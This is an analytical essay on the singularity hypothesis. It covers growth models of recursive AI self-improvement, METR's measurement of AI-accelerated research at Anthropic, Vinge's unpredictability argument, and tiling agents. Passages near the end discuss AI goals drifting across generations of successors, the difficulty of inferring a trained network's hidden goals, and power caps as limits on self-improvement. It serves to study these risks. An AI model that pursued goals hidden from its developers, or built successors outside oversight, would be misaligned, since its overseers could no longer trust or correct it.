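If C stays constant, this is the simple growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. r would be 1 if progress stayed equally easy in percentage terms and the workforce never changed. Feedback adds λ because better software supplies more researchers, and the depletion of easy ideas subtracts β. Growth therefore has a vertical asymptote only if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth runs away. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate falls over time.

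The model assumes that β is above 0, so everyone who uses it accepts Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. They disagree about whether this difficulty grows faster than the workforce. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows how much this matters. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, roughly a three-million-fold increase, while the research effort needed to keep up the pace rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. In Jones's equation, this makes β about a fifth of λ. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they were improving, their number could have grown far more than eighteenfold.

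The comparison leaves out factories, capital and the time experiments take, and the ratio for chips may not apply to AI software. But it shows that falling research productivity alone does not rule out an explosion.

The derivation also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the singularity hypothesis by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, a commenter objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two people, because the copies share the same ideas and blind spots. The co-author replied with an imaginary researcher called Ava, whom a laboratory could duplicate at will. Her copies could retrain and think of new things, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to hire less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for the first few copies but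 expected a large company staffed entirely by Avas to suffer from groupthink.

If the assumption fails, r falls. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) state a more general condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one of its inputs rises by 1%. They add up every route by which better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones. The direct route corresponds to Jones's 1 − β. The other runs through AI capability: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. The strength of this second route is the product of the elasticities along it. If the total across routes is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs. They roughly estimate that the total is still below 1 today.

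Thorstad's last objection matters for this condition. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 again, the direct route contributes 0.5. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the effective research workforce, the loop through AI contributes 0.7, and the total is 1.2. If the same gain adds only 0.5%, the loop contributes 0.35, and the total is 0.85. So if intelligence lags behind its inputs, that could prevent an explosion even when the depletion of ideas alone would not.

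Thorstad's evidence for such a lag is hard to interpret, though. Ord notes that the Elo rating used in chess and Go is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A program whose Elo rating rises linearly is therefore growing exponentially on that measure. Neither scale is obviously the true measure of intelligence, and we can't infer from either how much more AI research a stronger system can do.

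The elasticities may also change over time, which is how the model represents bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list several that could weaken the loop, including tasks that still need human judgement, a shortage of computing power for experiments and a lack of good data. An acceleration could begin and then die out once one of these limited progress.

Making A a measure of efficiency also has a drawback. Ord points out that the model then describes an explosion of AI labour, with ever more copies of a researcher who never gets any cleverer. In Vinge's terms, this is closer to weak superhumanity than to strong superhumanity. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also spend some of their effort on becoming more intelligent. He says nobody has yet modelled that process properly, partly because nobody agrees on how to quantify intelligence.

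### Faster than exponential without an asymptote

In the simple equation, growth that outpaces every exponential always reaches an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A, and that other equations allow something in between. His main example is:

growth of A = A × log A

The logarithm grows without limit, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the logarithm grows so slowly that A stays finite at every date. Starting from A = 2, with time in years and natural logarithms, A is about 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The number of digits in A grows exponentially, so mathematicians call this growth doubly exponential.

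An equation leads to an asymptote if the times A takes for each small step upwards, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. The asymptote comes at the end of that time. The faster A grows at a given level, the less time the step takes. The total is finite if A grows at a rate of A^1.01, but infinite if the rate is A × log A.

Ord thinks such an equation could describe real research. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Their combined output is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the word "singularity", had suggested the same form for much the same reason. He preferred it because he thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely, doubting that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

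By itself, this result would matter little, because A × log A lies in a narrow gap between exponential growth and growth towards an asymptote. Even a slight crowding of researchers or depletion of ideas could push growth out of that gap. The gap becomes much wider once the model includes the time needed to build each AI system.

### The time each generation takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny advance immediately helped produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to exist before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the "generation time".

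Suppose every round takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in the first five years, and reaches more than ten trillion in the sixth, but it is still finite every year. If A instead grows continuously at the rate A² from the same starting point, it becomes infinite after one year. A fixed generation time prevents this however quickly the gains grow, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each round adds a finite amount.

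An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to fall towards zero. It also has to fall fast enough. If the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total still grows without limit. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is two years. Ord proves that an asymptote appears exactly when two conditions both hold:

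- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

The rounds must shorten as required however large the gains are, but the gains do not have to grow. If the rounds do shorten this way, adding 1 to A in each round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in the nth round.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument that shows how self-improvement could run away. The argument assumes that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems do the research, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long: two years, one year, six months, three months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. If each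 machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years.

If every machine designed a successor 10% more intelligent than itself and every round took equally long, intelligence would grow exponentially. In Ord's framework, growth toward a vertical asymptote, where intelligence would become infinite in a finite time, would also require the machines to work faster and faster.

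Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades and designing better initial training takes months, while an AI may need only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and guides its work. But a model that only rewrites its scaffold will soon run out of useful changes, and to improve further it has to wait for improvements in training or chip-making.

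A minimum generation time would remove the asymptote from Solomonoff's example but still allow very fast growth. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings follow the original schedule and take just under four years. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, it has increased only 64-fold. From then on it doubles every month, and after five years it has increased about 260,000-fold.

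Ord expects a real explosion to pass through similar phases. Human researchers produce exponential progress at first. As AI takes over their work, each round gets shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off as capability nears some ceiling. He therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote as the default for an explosion. If he is right, even an accurate measurement of r above 1 would not mean that an asymptote was coming.

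### What an asymptote would mean in the world

If a growth model has an asymptote at some date, that is a reason to expect the model to fail before then. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes AI capability will actually become infinite. Physicists likewise treat singularities in their models as signs that something the model leaves out must take over. A model can still be useful until it fails. If capability rises a millionfold in the last two years before growth levels off, a model that describes those years covers the part that matters most.

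Ord mentions several limits that could end the growth: what any reasoner could work out without experiments, the resources of one solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information in the available training data. Growth might also stop before reaching any of these because of some weakness in the system that began it. He warns against assuming that an explosion would end in a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine, or that every explosion would end at the same level.

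Limits on the speed of improvement matter as well as limits on capability itself. Jafari and colleagues work out how a site's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth restrict the rate at which a system there could improve. If that rate can never exceed a fixed maximum, capability can grow at most linearly, so it can't become infinite at a finite date. They propose that operators and regulators could impose such a maximum, for example with power caps. This would guarantee only that capability stays finite at every date. A maximum high enough to allow a thousandfold rise in the first week would still meet that condition, even though each later week could add only the same amount again. The level of the cap therefore matters much more than the proof that capability stays finite.

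Some quantities can become infinite without anything strange happening. If an AI goes from making one mistake in every 100 tasks to one in every 10,000 and then to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 10,000 to infinity, while the success rate goes from 99% to 99.99% to 100%. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI stops completing it reliably. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

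Growth rates cannot reliably reveal an asymptote in advance either. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equation would suggest an asymptote. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would be finite at every future date. Whether there is an asymptote depends on how growth behaves at levels of capability nobody has reached. This supports Thorstad's complaint about arguing from a single moment, but it also weakens any argument that treats past declines in research productivity as proof of what AI researchers will face. Ord suggests measuring how generation times change, and says governments might require the leading laboratories to report them.

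A steep exponential could bring about Vinge's Singularity, so it does not require an asymptote. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the recent philosophical criticism, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the Singularity* goes further, arguing that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying.

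Ord gives an example in which the shape of the curve stays the same. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, and a rival a few months behind would face a much larger gap.

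## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, so recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is under way. It is less clear how much this speeds up progress, and whether progress would keep accelerating if the companies stopped adding people and chips. Most of the data comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

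### Code, surveys and tests

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude now writes much of it. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher gets done.

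Staff members' own estimates vary similarly widely. Anthropic's researchers put their gain from Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, at about fourfold, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues in which AI made software engineers less productive.

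METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. Few people had answered, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI might greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

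Tests of research skill avoid the problem of self-reports. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. On optimisation problems, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. These tests don't measure how much faster a whole company moves, because a company also has to wait for experiments, chips and decisions.

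### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and surveys of each team. METR also interviewed staff about 15 times.

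METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. The unreleased models matter because, as thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when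 Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted that a feedback loop caused Anthropic's burst of progress in early 2026. He thought it more plausible that the company had made gains early that would otherwise have come later, because its Mythos model cost about five times as much as earlier models and so was probably much larger.

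METR's evidence partly answers both. Its baseline period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain a doubling after October 2025. METR also saw the figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

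People still run the research, and AI mostly assists them. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

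Twelvefold productivity is hard to reconcile with twofold progress if both figures are literally true. Staff may be exaggerating, or may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. But some of the gap could be real, because a researcher who writes an experiment in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for chips to run it.

METR might also be overestimating the speed-up. Chan and Huamani report two of METR's reasons for caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The benchmarks consist of "well-specified tasks" that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

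Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

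One comparison suggests that outside access makes a difference. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

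All this concerns one company. If Anthropic's rivals are speeding up less, or more, METR's figures would not show it.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues address the other question, whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it needs no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. To find out, they multiply three quantities and check whether the product is above 1:

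- How much algorithms improve as research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level, has roughly tripled each year. So have staff and the computing power for experiments, which makes this ratio about 1.
- How much more capable models become as algorithms improve. They estimate this at about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of efficiency, on the assumption that better algorithms are worth as much as more chips.
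- How much research effort rises as models become more capable. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

The first two quantities determine the value the third would need. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder, so research effort must also double each time to keep up the pace. Better models would therefore have to double research effort for every 4.5 points, or increase it by roughly 15% per point. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

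The figure for the actual gain comes from Anthropic's staff, who reported a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If productivity went from no gain to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9%. To meet the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research about ten times as productive.

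The paper calls this very rough, and the gap between 9% and 15% is less certain than it looks. One of the existing estimates it lists is by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who thinks algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. But the 9% is probably too high as well, even if staff judged their own productivity correctly, because people are only one input to research. One study cited in the paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

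| Assumptions | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| As Cunningham and colleagues published them | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Labour makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

The loop is too weak in three of the four rows, which gives some support to the authors' conclusion. But an average over 16 points may understate what the latest models add, and the authors think the figure is rising. The newer polls at Anthropic are a reason to take that seriously. If staff really became twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the best internal model, the gain would meet the published threshold as long as the new model is less than about 4.5 points better. But these polls have all the weaknesses of the earlier ones, and they also need the correction for labour's share.

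The second quantity may also depend on computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues have evidence that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. If so, better algorithms may bring little until a company has enough chips to use them, and the threshold would be higher. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out money. More capable models earn more revenue, which buys more of the chips and data that make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop is already operating at AI companies, though it works more slowly.

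### Faster without running away

METR's doubling and the 9% estimate can both be right, because a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress much faster as long as outside inputs keep growing.

Suppose the product of the three quantities is 0.5. Then every 1% of progress that comes from more staff and chips leads, through better AI, to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on. The additions sum to 1%, so progress settles at twice the speed it would have had without AI's help and stays there. If the companies stopped adding staff and chips, it would slow down. For a product s that is below 1 and stays constant, the model of Cunningham and colleagues implies:

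long-run speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Their published figures put s at about 0.6, which would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast. If AI caused all of the acceleration that METR found, and the pace had already settled, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to an s between about 0.2 and 0.7. Increases in s have a larger effect near the threshold. An s of 0.75 makes progress four times as fast and an s of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast, though neither produces a runaway.

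A speed-up of any size is therefore poor evidence that the loop has passed 1. Better evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the growth of staff and chips stayed constant or slowed. Checking for this requires knowing how much companies spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish these figures, and they found almost no data on spending to run AI for research. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not disclose how large the share had become.

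Even if s passed 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. For example, if the code that runs on the chips uses only half their capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, and further gains have to come from elsewhere. They also think AI could get much better at easily checked tasks such as coding and mathematics without improving as fast at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

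METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times as new data came in, and it is not confident in its view. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks.

### Vinge's forecast in 2026

Vinge's predicted range for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence ends in 2030, and some people close to the industry now expect something similar at about that time. In May 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Todd, who had been sceptical about the feedback loop, has since extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

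Other forecasters were more cautious, at least before this year's evidence. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's doubling concerns a different measure and a single company, so it doesn't show that either group was wrong.

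Vinge's first sign, automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs, has partly come true. Claude now writes much of the code at the company that makes it, and programming is skilled work. But Vinge also expected mass technological unemployment, and the figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite show little evidence of it. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies a slight fall in employment.

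Vinge also predicted that ideas would spread ever faster. He gave no proper way to measure this, and developers may now be deliberately slowing the spread of the most valuable ideas in AI. Anthropic, for example, withheld the details of its speed-up so that other developers could not use them.

Vinge's hardware forecast has done best. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months and that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth comes from companies buying many more chips as well as better ones, so money, electricity and local politics now matter more than they did in Vinge's argument. Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Vinge's later worry, that disappointing software would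 end demand for faster machines, looks wrong so far.

Vinge also deserves credit for a less famous prediction, that amplifying human intelligence ("IA") would be easier than replacing it ("AI"). METR found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, so in this field, at least, IA has come first. Vinge hoped IA would spread widely, but much of the present gain goes to the staff of a few companies.

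There is little evidence yet that each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last. Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. That is fast, but three dates are too few to show a trend, and a later model was not necessarily built with the earlier one's help.

### Whether the singularity has begun

*Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) contains a lecture that Clark gave on 17 October at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity had begun. He used "singularity" to mean a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology, so that people struggle to keep up. He quoted Vinge's paper in support.

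Like Thorstad, Clark starts from the problem that ideas seem to be getting harder to find, but he thinks AI changes this because it can now do some of the researchers' work. In mathematics, people have used AI to propose solutions to longstanding problems, including the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Biologists have used it to design viruses from scratch, and drugs that AI largely designed are in trials. AI systems can also increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own.

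These examples show that AI contributes to discoveries, but they do not show that science as a whole has become faster. Someone would have to measure the rate of discovery before and after, as METR did for one company's models. Clark himself expects most of the acceleration in "the coming years". In the terms of the growth models, AI labour adds researchers but does not make ideas easier to find. Clark is also not a neutral judge, because he is a founder of a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. He told his readers that he is both a narrator of AI progress and one of the people causing it.

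In Chalmers's loose sense of "singularity", Clark's claim is reasonable for AI research but much weaker for everything else. It is harder to defend if the word means Good's intelligence explosion, because the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though the estimated margin is unreliable. In the strictest sense, which requires infinite capability, no measurement made in 2026 could establish that the singularity has begun.

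The singularity in Vinge's own sense has two conditions, the first being that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Claude beats people at a growing list of research tasks, but METR found that people were in charge at Anthropic, with AI assisting them. One could argue that a researcher and Claude together are already superhuman, which is Vinge's third route. If so, the singularity may have begun, but by that standard a mathematician with a computer might have met this condition decades ago.

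The second condition is that existing models of the future fail. Some forecasts have missed. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. But METR could still compare the new pace with the old trend, and Cunningham and colleagues could analyse the new pace with an equation from 1995.

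## Whether anything can be predicted beyond the singularity

Vinge encountered the prediction problem as a fiction writer before he had a theory about it. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and he later recalled having once tried to write a similar story about a human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), quotes his account. The editor John Campbell rejected the story about the human, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails wherever minds greater than ours appear.

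But novelists have an unusually hard time predicting beyond the singularity, because they have to write what a superhuman character says and invents, line by line. Someone planning for the future can use much less detailed predictions, such as whether people will still be alive.

The usual argument for Vinge's "opaque wall" is that predicting an agent's exact actions requires being as smart as the agent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, and Arbital calls it Vinge's Principle. The principle applies only to unaided prediction, since anyone with a copy of a chess program can find its next move by running it. It also fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a person who knows the best reply to every move can't be beaten by a superintelligence. Even where the principle holds, it covers only exact actions, so the argument for a complete wall also needs the premise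 that nothing worth knowing about the future can be known without predicting those actions.

### The 1998 discussion

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the science fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen. Moravec, Drexler, Good and Stent were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied, and an open debate followed for two weeks in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later republished eight participants' comments under the same title.

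The case for unknowability rested mostly on an analogy. In a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues' (1998) selection from the debate, Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a person and a chimpanzee or goldfish. Yudkowsky, then an unreserved enthusiast for the Singularity, had a better argument, which was that people's expectations rest on evolution, physics at the everyday scale and game theory, and that none of these would survive. Game theory, for example, assumes conflicting goals, limited resources and more than one agent, and any of these might be missing.

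Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all. People can, and he argued that a mind with general language and logic can follow the outline of ideas it would never have had. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, thought superhuman minds might differ from ours only as a new computer differs from an old one, which he suggested is a much smaller difference than that between any computer and a wristwatch.

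These are good replies to the claim that superhuman thought is incomprehensible in principle, but they help little with forecasting. Newton could not have predicted quantum mechanics, even though he could have learned it from a textbook. And an explanation that takes a thousand years to follow doesn't help people plan.

Hal Finney, who took part in the mailing-list debate, argued that useful predictions do not require understanding. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they avoid large animals, which helps protect them from people who would harm them. Lice and cockroaches manage to live among us. People might likewise correctly predict the few things about superhuman minds that matter most to human survival. The comparison is less comforting than it looks, because butterflies evolved this behavior over a very long period in which those with worse instincts died.

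Nielsen looked for limits that apply to any mind. Signalling faster than light is very probably impossible. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed this only in 1982, though they had known the relevant facts since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, ordinary or quantum, can solve certain problems efficiently. Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity, any goal that humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable, but he accepted that Nielsen had found counterexamples. Physical limits are the safest forecasts available, but they leave open almost everything people want to know. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

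Bostrom thought that if many independent agents competed after the Singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. Natural selection could also support predictions, because among agents that copy themselves, the kinds that gather resources and multiply will come to outnumber the others, however intelligent each kind is. But both arguments require a population of competitors, and Bostrom suspected there might not be one. How much an economist can predict about the world after the Singularity therefore depends on whether a singleton forms.

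Bostrom also pointed out that if nobody can know anything about that world, nobody has a reason to try to make the Singularity go well. Vinge clearly did not believe this. He told Hanson that if takeoff was slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

Vinge conceded more than his reputation suggests, admitting that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He was more confident of a milder claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and harder to understand. He had even come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but with extraordinarily good intuition. In 2005, he still said only that what followed the Singularity would be less knowable and predictable than earlier advances, though he compared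 his guesses about its software to a tadpole's speculations on wetlands management.

Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally, and thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that they can't picture what their descendants might become in a billion years, but Vinge expected a change of that size within decades. Hanson wanted a focused argument about timing and never got it. By mid-September he had conceded defeat, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

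### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky later worked out more precisely what people can still predict. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had written the criterion by which it chose them, so they knew it would try to win. As a chess program improves, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty.

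Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each one 5%. Imagine a second machine, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On any given turn, your predictions for both machines are the same, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

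If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably drawn a bad move at random, and your prospects have improved. But Deep Blue would make that move only if it rated it above the one you thought best, so it has probably found something you missed, and your prospects are worse. Your knowledge of Deep Blue therefore includes a belief about how it chooses moves, as well as the probabilities you wrote down. That belief adds something to the probabilities only because you can't calculate every way the game might continue.

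Chess is a favourable example for the prediction that the smarter side wins, because both sides start with equal pieces. A beginner with enough extra pieces can beat a master. The philosopher Max More made a similar point about the wider world in 1998, arguing that a superintelligence would still need money, other people's cooperation and time for experiments. So the prediction is only as reliable as one's estimate of how much intelligence matters in the contest.

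We also have to know what the machine is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into its code, but developers who train a neural network have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Arbital suggests that if a machine's past actions had an easily described consequence, we might guess that this consequence is its goal and expect its future actions to bring it about too. But two goals can produce the same behaviour for years, until a situation arises where they require different actions. A superintelligence is likely to bring about many such situations.

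In 1998, Bostrom proposed a shortcut for predicting what comes after the singularity. He argued that because people will build the first superintelligence, its values will probably be ones that influential people hold at the time. Each of those values defines a state of the world that would satisfy it best, and the world will tend to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis. It assumes that the builders will give the machine the values they intend unless they make a serious mistake, which alignment researchers came to doubt.

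### Trusting a successor

A machine that designs a better machine faces the same difficulty as Deep Blue's programmers did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the rule to agents that build successors or modify their own code. Such an agent must decide whether to switch on its successor without knowing what the successor will do. Reasoning about a mind under this constraint is called Vingean reflection.

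The main attempt to formalise it is tiling agents theory, which studies how an agent could approve a successor of its own kind, which could approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The agent cannot check its successor's actions one by one, so it has to prove a general statement about them, such as that the successor only takes actions it has first proved safe.

Mathematical logic makes it hard for a designer to prove that its successor will act safely. Suppose that both use the same formal system for their proofs. The designer knows that the successor will act only if the system proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the designer also has to prove that whatever the system proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that proves "if this system proves P, then P is true" also proves P. If the designer could prove that extra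 step for every possible action, the system would prove every possible action safe, including the dangerous ones.

The designer can avoid this by giving its successor a weaker system, whose reliability the stronger one can prove. But each generation would then have to reason with a weaker system than the one before, which is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion.

Real machines might not need proof. People hand companies and countries to successors on much weaker evidence, and AI developers rely on tests. But small risks add up over many generations. If each new machine had a 1% chance of ending up with different goals from its designer, the original goals would have about a 61% chance of lasting through the 49 generations in Chalmers's example. If the risk were 0.1%, they would have about a 95% chance.

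*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* says that the older work on tiling is still relevant, but that the basic argument is simpler. Most features of a mind do not last in the presence of strong goal-seeking, so anyone who wants a machine never to kill all humans has to know what would make that feature last.

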